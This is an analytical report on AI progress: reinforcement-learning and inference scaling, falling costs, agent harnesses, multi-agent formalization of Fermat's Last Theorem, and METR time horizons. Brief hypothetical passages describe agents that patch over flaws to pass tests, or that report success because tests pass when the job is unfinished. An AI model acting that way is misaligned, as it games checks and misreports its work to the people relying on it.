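Cheng and colleagues' results only partly support this. After training on mathematics, their models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task that the original 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. The trained model used fewer approaches per question, but about 13% of its answers took an approach missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same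 question. Sixteen answers are too few to prove that the original model could never have found those approaches.

Chess allows a cleaner test because researchers can control all of the model's training data. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and taught them to write out possible continuations before moving. They then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding the models only when every move was right. On easy puzzles, this mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, and sometimes reinforced wrong moves.

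Models with lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the highest compute level. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematics, showed the same two patterns. As total training compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a chess model with 20 million parameters. In these models, which are tiny by commercial standards, the two kinds of training complement each other. A laboratory that stopped improving its pretrained models would get less from its reinforcement learning.

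### A hundred times more thinking

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering. A reasoning model uses more of it by writing more tokens before it gives its final answer. Each token becomes input for those that follow, so the model can keep intermediate results and revisit mistakes.

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its AIME accuracy, one against training compute and one against inference compute, both without numbers on the horizontal axis. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimates that each horizontal axis covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. The rule of thumb in the table is based on these figures and assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points.

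| Compute relative to the start | Accuracy with more inference compute | Accuracy with more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 100 | 80% | 50% |
| 1,000 | | 65% |
| 10,000 | | 80% |

A later OpenAI chart covering the training of o1 and o3 roughly fits the last column. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in training compute.

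Ord's larger point is that part of the progress since 2024 came from spending more to run models. The first reasoning models cost perhaps 1% more to train than the models they started from. In the example he analysed, this training somewhat improved answers of the same length, but most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times longer. A developer pays for training once, but pays for those tokens every time someone asks a question.

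Developers can also use inference compute to make repeated attempts, keeping the first one that a checker accepts. In late 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor reported in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that with a slightly imperfect checker, performance on coding tasks often peaked at about 10 attempts and then fell. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the tests would accept about 100 correct programs and 495 wrong ones. More attempts make it more likely that the tests accept something, but an accepted program still has only a 17% chance of working. If a wrong program does more harm than no program, it is better to stop early.

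### One bit per attempt

Ord gave a reason to expect reinforcement learning to take a lot of compute. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information, while a pass-or-fail check gives at most 1 bit for a whole attempt. If the attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens before anyone can check the result, the difference is a factor on the order of a million.

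Ord cautioned that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Much of the information in web text is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while success at a task nearly always matters. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit. Commenting on a forum copy of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a reader objected that a fixed disadvantage, however large, shifts the curve of performance against compute without making it flatter. For the argument to explain a shallower slope, learning efficiency would have to fall during training, and fall faster than it does in pretraining. Longer attempts could have that effect, but the argument needs this additional step.

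The cost argument doesn't depend on information theory. When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its rivals were close. He estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which no company could afford. He expected the cheap gains to end after perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5.

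### What the critics answered, and newer measurements

The best objection to comparing the two slopes, from the same forum discussion, is that more inference compute helps a given model only up to a plateau, which reinforcement learning can raise. Nobody expects GPT-4 to match GPT-5 by reasoning for longer. Ord agreed that training makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that someone must still pay for it, and that if many consumers pay about a dollar a day, few will pay a thousand. The critic expected customers to pay much more once models could finish longer and more valuable tasks. That seems plausible for software companies but much less so for households.

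Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questioned the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on a few points read from an unlabelled chart. Better training methods can also change the slope. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that, by Epoch AI's reading, has more than twice the slope of the DeepSeek method on comparable tests. Doubling the slope would make the last column of the table match the middle one, although the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3.

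Khatri and colleagues describe the returns with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute. R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the share rises. A curve fitted to the early part of a run closely predicted the final result. Some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more, so researchers who compare methods on small runs can pick the wrong one unless they extrapolate the whole curve.

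Cheng and colleagues set a harder test, using tasks unlike the training problems. They fitted their curves to the first 200 steps and continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The predictions held up well in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. The model trained only on mathematics kept gaining at about the same rate for each doubling of compute, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Gains from reinforcement learning can therefore be predictable but short-lived, and when they fade depends on the training problems.

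Progress had not slowed overall by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored about as high as Epoch AI's trend line predicted. This counts against the more pessimistic reading of Ord's essay, though he had called a slowdown secondary to his main claim, that increases in compute would contribute less to progress. It is also an imperfect test, because OpenAI had returned to larger pretraining by then. Epoch AI also noted that models were getting better at reasoning within a single pass, before writing any intermediate steps, which fits poorly with the idea that models only gained time to think. Reinforcement learning did not seem to be the cause, and Epoch AI suggested that the improvement might depend on larger models.

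### The falling price of a score

Higher running costs matter less if they are temporary. Epoch AI reports that, on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months.

For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. This price fell much faster than average, partly because prices fall fastest soon after a score is first reached. The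 rate of decline starts at about 75-fold a year and slows to under fivefold after two years.

Artificial Analysis found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from two months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task.

Other measures of price fall more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates of the yearly price decline that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used list prices across the whole market instead of the cheapest option, and adjusted them for the models' abilities. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months. Zhu's data do not establish a decline in the price of a completed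 task, although they cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's figure. A careful buyer with a fixed need has therefore saved a great deal, while one who always wants the newest model and gives it longer tasks each year may save nothing.

The supply of computing matters too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At the 4.6-fold rate, a hundredfold increase in total use would take about three years.

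### Small models with large teachers

Distillation is one reason that small models can match scores that once required large ones. A strong model solves many problems and writes out its reasoning, the developer discards the solutions with wrong answers, and a smaller model learns to predict the remaining ones token by token. This avoids the shortage of information that Ord described, because the small model gets feedback on every token. It can learn from a few examples an approach that the large model may have needed thousands of attempts to find.

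Better training data and methods also help, and together these changes let small models beat much larger older ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. Size is therefore a poor guide when comparing models of different ages. It may still matter, though, because a small model's abilities may depend on first training a large teacher model.

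Training one model to copy another can also damage its other skills. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen family. One, also a Qwen model, improved at some knowledge and planning tasks but lost ability in many other areas. The other, from Google's Gemma family, got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. Epoch AI warned that heavily distilled models seem brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The measured fall in prices may therefore overstate how much cheaper useful work has become.

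### Is it all still scaling?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the shift to reinforcement learning as a continuation of scaling. He wrote that every so often "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit" (quoted in Ord's essay on inefficiency). This view has good precedent in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, which named search and learning as the two methods that make best use of growing computation. Long reasoning resembles search, and reinforcement learning is a form of learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also found power laws in reinforcement learning outside language models, linking training compute to the best model size and settings.

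But the wider claim is less useful to investors than the old one. Narayanan and colleagues argued that from GPT-1 to GPT-4, developers "merely" had to increase model size, data and compute. Scaling inference compute instead involves many techniques that work on some problems and fail on others. A company that can't say which input it will scale next is relying partly on discoveries it hasn't made yet.

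The wider claim implies three testable predictions. If a developer keeps its method fixed and adds reinforcement learning or inference compute, scores should rise along a curve that can be forecast from earlier results. The gains should extend to tasks outside the training set, and laboratories with much more compute should usually lead. Repeated plateaus with a fixed method would count against the claim, as would gains confined to the trained tasks or a series of leading models from laboratories with small budgets. So far, the forecasts work well in mathematics and less reliably elsewhere.

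Falling prices only weakly support the claim. If reaching the same score costs a thirteenth of what it did a year ago, something other than extra spending produced the improvement. Counting such savings as more "effective compute", as Aschenbrenner did, only makes the claim harder to refute. To make it testable, its proponents need to specify the input, the unit and the range in advance.

### Why judgement may improve more slowly than coding

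The programmer's agent from the start of this report can test in seconds whether its repair works, but it has no such test for whether the repair was wise. If two versions of the agent both pass the tests, one that finds the design flaw behind a fault earns the same reward as one that adds a patch to hide it. There is often no quick way to check the choices that matter most when an agent works unsupervised, such as when to stop and ask or whether to release the program tonight.

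Judgement could still improve as a side effect, since skills sometimes transfer, but the evidence is uneven. Narayanan and colleagues report that o1 improved greatly on its predecessors in mathematics, physics and law-school admission tests, less in biology and econometrics, and hardly at all in English. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, and on many unrelated tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Ord recalled that DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but that learning one game usually interfered with learning another. Language models start from much broader knowledge, so this comparison may be too pessimistic.

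Developers can also have people or other models grade work that has no automatic check, and use those grades as rewards. Since o1, they have put much of their effort into new domains. This widens the range of trainable skills, but the model learns whatever the grader rewards, including mistakes. Slow feedback on long projects is harder to avoid. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, considered training on month-long projects and wrote, "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." Partial grades during the project would help if someone could tell in the first week whether it was going well.

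## How a model becomes a system that can act

A job such as repairing a program takes dozens or hundreds of actions, and the harness has to carry out each one. The second step of the scaling narrative, from smarter models to more capable systems, therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* whether the model, the harness or the fit between them limits what agents can do.

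### One repair, from start to finish

Suppose the faulty program with forty files runs a web shop, and it sometimes charges sales tax twice. The owner asks an agent to find the cause and fix it. The harness puts this goal into the model's context, the text the model receives before it produces its next output. The harness also adds instructions and a list of tools for searching, opening and editing files and for running the program's tests.

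The model replies with a request to search for "tax". The harness confirms that the agent has permission, runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then sends a request to open the most promising file. A few turns later it finds that the basket page and the checkout page both add tax. It saves a note about this, removes the tax from the checkout page and runs the tests. One fails because the invoice page relied on the old checkout figure. The model reads the error message, corrects the invoice page and runs the tests again. When they all pass, it writes a report and stops.

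Guo and colleagues divide the harness's work into six parts: presenting observations, managing the context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing notes and files, and checking results and enforcing limits. The repair can go wrong at any of them. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the harness has to drop or condense older material. If the note about the two pages is lost in the process, the agent may later put the tax back.

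The agent may also pick the wrong tool, such as one that replaces a whole file when only one line needs to change. Good tool design makes this less likely. Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, an early coding agent, as the first measured case. Its developers redesigned how the model viewed and edited files, and the same model then did substantially better on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults.

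Other failures come at the end of the job. The agent may report success because the tests pass, although no test covers discounted orders. Or it may stop after correcting the checkout page and leave the invoices wrong. A harness can run checks that the model did not write, or prompt the model to continue while items on a task list are unfinished. A stronger model would also make both failures less likely, so it is hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the harness or the model.

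### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of memory

The harness's contribution is unusually easy to see in ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. An agent has to explore, work out what its moves do and remember what it has learned. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026 and reported that people could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1%.

GPT-5.6 Sol still had low scores on ARC-AGI-3 in July, although it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score tripled when the company changed two settings in the harness. One setting preserved the model's earlier reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, condensed the history when it grew long. In one game, where no leading model had got past the first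 level with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol now completed all six levels. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the test setup, but the explanation is plausible because an agent that loses its reasons for earlier moves has to keep working out the same rules.

The next two flagship models also did much better with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's standard score, which cost $26,000 to obtain. Mowshowitz's article on GPT-6.2 Astra gives its November results, including a perfect score that Faisal (2026) also reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

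| | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

With the same model, the adapted setup scores 37 points higher than the standard setup in the first row and 30 points higher in the second. The newer model scores 8 points higher than the older one on the standard setup, but barely higher on the adapted setup, where the older model was already close to the maximum. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) indicates that the two GPT-6 Astra runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, so the gap between them may not be due to the setup alone.

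*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) cites the gap as evidence that the harness produced the score. That is a fair explanation of the last 37 points, but it doesn't account for the first 62.7. Leading models had scored under 1% six months earlier, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Unless the standard harness changed substantially after March, better models account for most of that rise.

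Which score better reflects GPT-6.2 Astra's ability depends on what the test is for. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, so it partly tests how well the model selects what to write down, a skill an agent needs in unfamiliar surroundings. But a company deploying an agent can choose a harness that suits its model, so the adapted score is more relevant to that company.

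A specialised system can also make up for a less general model. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's open-source ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. The result shows that a system can score highly without a frontier laboratory's model, though the contest had its own conditions, so the score doesn't rank Tufa's system above GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The same compute, divided among several agents

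A harness can also run several agents on one job. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) tested when this helps. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each working alone and in four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and the software joined their results together. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked what came back. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The researchers kept the tools and prompts the same and gave teams of up to four agents the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each team member had fewer turns.

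They tested 260 combinations of model, team and task set. The table gives a single agent's average score and the relative change for two of the four kinds of team. For example, +80.8% in financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
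| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Across all the teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%, but individual results included very large gains and losses. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations. The planning tasks couldn't be usefully divided this way. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two contributed nothing useful, and their messages used computation that the team needed for reasoning.

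Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their full formula picked the best arrangement of agents in 87% of the cases not used to fit it, compared with 54% for a formula that used only the model's capability. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, and the 45% threshold fits the results in the table only loosely. Teams gained little on web research and command-line work, even though single agents fall below the threshold there. On office tasks, where single agents are already above it, agents that debated as equals still outperformed a single agent by 5.6%. Whether a task divides into separate parts seems to be a better guide to whether extra agents will help.

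The paper also estimates that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for agents with a coordinator. Those figures measure extra work in the agents' logs, and the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

The experiment also varied the model while keeping the harness fixed. Models with higher scores on a general index of ability did better across the arrangements, and the gains neither sped up nor levelled off over the range tested. This is good evidence for the second step of the scaling narrative, at least for models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

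The results on teams may not hold for newer systems. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, and no team had more than four members. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) pointed out that many agent teams at the time relied on elaborate prompts, and predicted that developers would start training models to cooperate. The fixed budget isolates the effect of teamwork, but companies usually add agents to spend more computation on a problem.

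### Dozens of agents and a 350-year-old theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. To formalize it, the agents rewrote it in Lean, the language of the Riemann proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that they produced 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens, and that people had expected the job to take years.

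The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project after some early progress. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. The platform maintains a graph that links each theorem to the smaller statements it depends on, so any agent can see what remains to be proved. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results.

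People gave the agents very little direction during the run. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the project, reports that people wrote the one-line goal in Lean and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. However, the agents relied heavily on work people had already done. They followed a published version of Wiles's argument, used Mathlib (Lean's large community library), and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

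The log also records how the agents guarded against false claims of success. Before work began on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones. On the last evening, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved, and the second agent found the mistake in its own review. When the platform marked the theorem as proved, an agent warned the staff that the result still needed an independent check, because Prove2Me had compiled each piece separately. The staff then rebuilt the whole proof, and two outside checking programs accepted it. However, Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they give little evidence of how often the agents were less careful.

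Lean guarantees that a proof is correct, but not that it is well organised. Claude estimated, in an assessment included in the log, that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat another word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Agents working separately had little reason to remove duplicates, since Lean accepts them.

### A thousand agents with fewer instructions

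Anthropic repeated the job with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the earlier run and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. They worked without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering them. One lead agent divided the work among the other 999, and they coordinated through a shared database and ordinary version-control software. An automatic classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran.

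A better model may have partly replaced the specialised harness here, but the comparison can't show how much the new model contributed, because the number of agents, the tools and the starting material changed too. Anthropic gave the team 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions those milestones used, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. Identifying the 59 results that lead to Fermat's Last Theorem is much of the work of planning the proof.

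The harness still did some simple but necessary work. It sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue, in case it would otherwise stop early. It also gave every agent its own virtual machine. When Anthropic had put teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

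### The longest proof, and why both jobs suited teams

Axiom Math, an AI company, took on an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

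People had a larger role here than in the first Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and shows the initial blueprint that the company gave the agents. The job also involved more than translation, as Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record, including one that needed a different approach to avoid a faulty argument.

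Both theorems break into thousands of statements that agents can prove in parallel. Each statement specifies exactly what an agent must prove, and other agents can use the result without knowing the proof. Lean checks each proof automatically, so a mistake in one rarely spreads to others. Most importantly, mathematicians had already worked out how to prove both theorems. The web shop has few of these advantages. Its files affect one another in ways that no formal statement describes, and passing tests is much weaker evidence of correctness than a checked proof.

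Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and responses. They have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. With formalization, almost all the cooperation takes the first form.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a funded project to formalize the same theorem, called the Fermat result extraordinary. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said we learn nothing about mathematics itself from it.

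### Naam's case against swarms

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents mainly add speed. They get through many problems faster, but on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

The formalization projects are compatible with this view because they were enormous jobs made up of pieces that single agents could handle. Some of Naam's other evidence is weaker. At OpenAI, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This suggests diminishing returns to AI activity, but many of those tokens may have gone to work other than experiments, and a chip shortage could limit experiments no matter how many agents a company has.

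Ord has quantified the loss from working in parallel. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to perform equally well. Each of the four used half as many as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. In general, using ten times as many agents improves performance about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. At the lower end of that range, 1,000 agents would do about 30 times as much as one in the same period, at 1,000 times the cost. That is a long extrapolation, but it explains why a company in a hurry might still pay for a swarm. Ord considered the returns high enough to make a runaway acceleration of AI research more likely, whereas Naam expects diminishing returns to prevent one.

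OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is the hardest case for Naam's argument. Noah Smith, the blogger who published Naam's essay, notes that many people credit the solution to a large swarm. If they are right, a swarm has already contributed to the kind of result Naam considers hard to reach. Testing this would require giving one agent the same model and the same number of tokens and seeing whether it also succeeded. Smith also questions how much the dispute matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily.

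Naam accepts that better ways of dividing problems could change this conclusion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats such methods as a technology in their own right. On this view, progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or the ability to divide it up and combine the results. Prove2Me improved that ability for formal mathematics. Software projects and scientific research would need their own equivalents, which are harder to build where no program can check whether each piece is right.

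## The length of task that AI can finish alone

In the formalization projects, agents worked for days with little direction, but a computer could check everything they produced. For software work more generally, supporters of the scaling narrative most often cite the time horizon measured by METR, the evaluation group whose early tests of GPT-4 Aschenbrenner used. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length means how long the task takes a person. It is the closest figure there is to a direct measurement of the third step, from capable systems to autonomous ones.

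### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. The researchers hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, a type of average that one very slow person raises less than they would an ordinary mean. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

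Each model, running in a harness, attempted each task about eight times without human help, and software scored every attempt as a success or a failure. The team then fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon. β determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the chance of success is σ(0), or 50%.

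The table shows invented results for an agent that attempts four jobs on the web shop's program, ten times each.

| Job | Human time (t) | Successes in 10 attempts | Probability on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one country's tax rate | 15 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| Add discount codes | 1 hour | 7 | 68% |
| Find and fix the double tax charge | 4 hours | 3 | 32% |
| Rebuild the invoice system | 16 hours | 1 | 9% |

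With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of a job's length counts as one step. The best fit is then h = 2 hours and β = 0.76. Adding discount codes takes one hour, which is one step below the horizon, so the curve gives a success rate of σ(0.76), or 68%. The agent's 80% horizon, where the curve passes through 80%, is about 34 minutes. The agent never attempted a two-hour job or a 34-minute one, so both horizons depend on the assumption that success declines with job length along a curve of this shape.

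### What a 10-hour horizon means

The hours in a 10-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the AI runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

An AI with a 10-hour horizon should succeed in about half of its attempts at 10-hour tasks like METR's, which mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. That doesn't mean it can do any 10-hour job. Even among METR's tasks, its chance of success varies. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to METR's estimate of its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't show which group a job belongs to, which an owner would need to know to decide whether to hand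 it over.

The people METR timed were also new to each task. In a small test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the programmers who maintained it. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, a 10-hour task by METR's measure would take someone who already knew the program between half an hour and two hours.

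METR also excludes long jobs that are easy to divide. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, the length of the Fermat formalization is hard to determine, because the agents proved the theorem in thousands of separate pieces but also had to keep those pieces consistent.

The 50% threshold is the measure's most obvious weakness for judging unsupervised work. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate. How much shorter a 99% horizon would be depends partly on how the risk of failure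 builds up during a task, which *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tries to infer from METR's data.

### From seconds to hours

METR first published the trend in March 2025. The paper, since updated with later models, reports that horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year.

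The way models failed also changed. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to the model repeating an action that had already failed, compared with only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1. However, o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 failed on harder tasks, but an agent that can recover from a mistake is much more likely to finish a long task.

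METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives some of the new estimates. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, so its later figures may differ from these.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
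| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 on the old ones. For models since 2024, it was 89 days instead of 109. Part of this apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks. The new collection lowered the estimate for this version of GPT-4 by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper although neither model had changed. METR also switched to different testing software, but three models it ran on the new tasks under both systems each had almost the same horizon in both. The switch affected results far less than the choice of harness did on ARC-AGI-3.

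### The scale runs out of tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took contractors eight hours or less, and that METR needed longer ones. When a model completes nearly all of the tasks, its success curve falls to 50% at a task length beyond most of the data. For Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% range was already more than four times the bottom. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For a model close to that limit, the tasks could show that the horizon was long but could not measure it precisely.

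The next month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. By the autumn, METR was relying more on other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of one machine-learning task and information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. That judgment may well be right, but it doesn't give outsiders a measurement they can plot on a chart.

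The pace had also surprised people at METR. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in early 2026, noted that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of that year. Cotra's forecasts from the previous month already felt "much too conservative".

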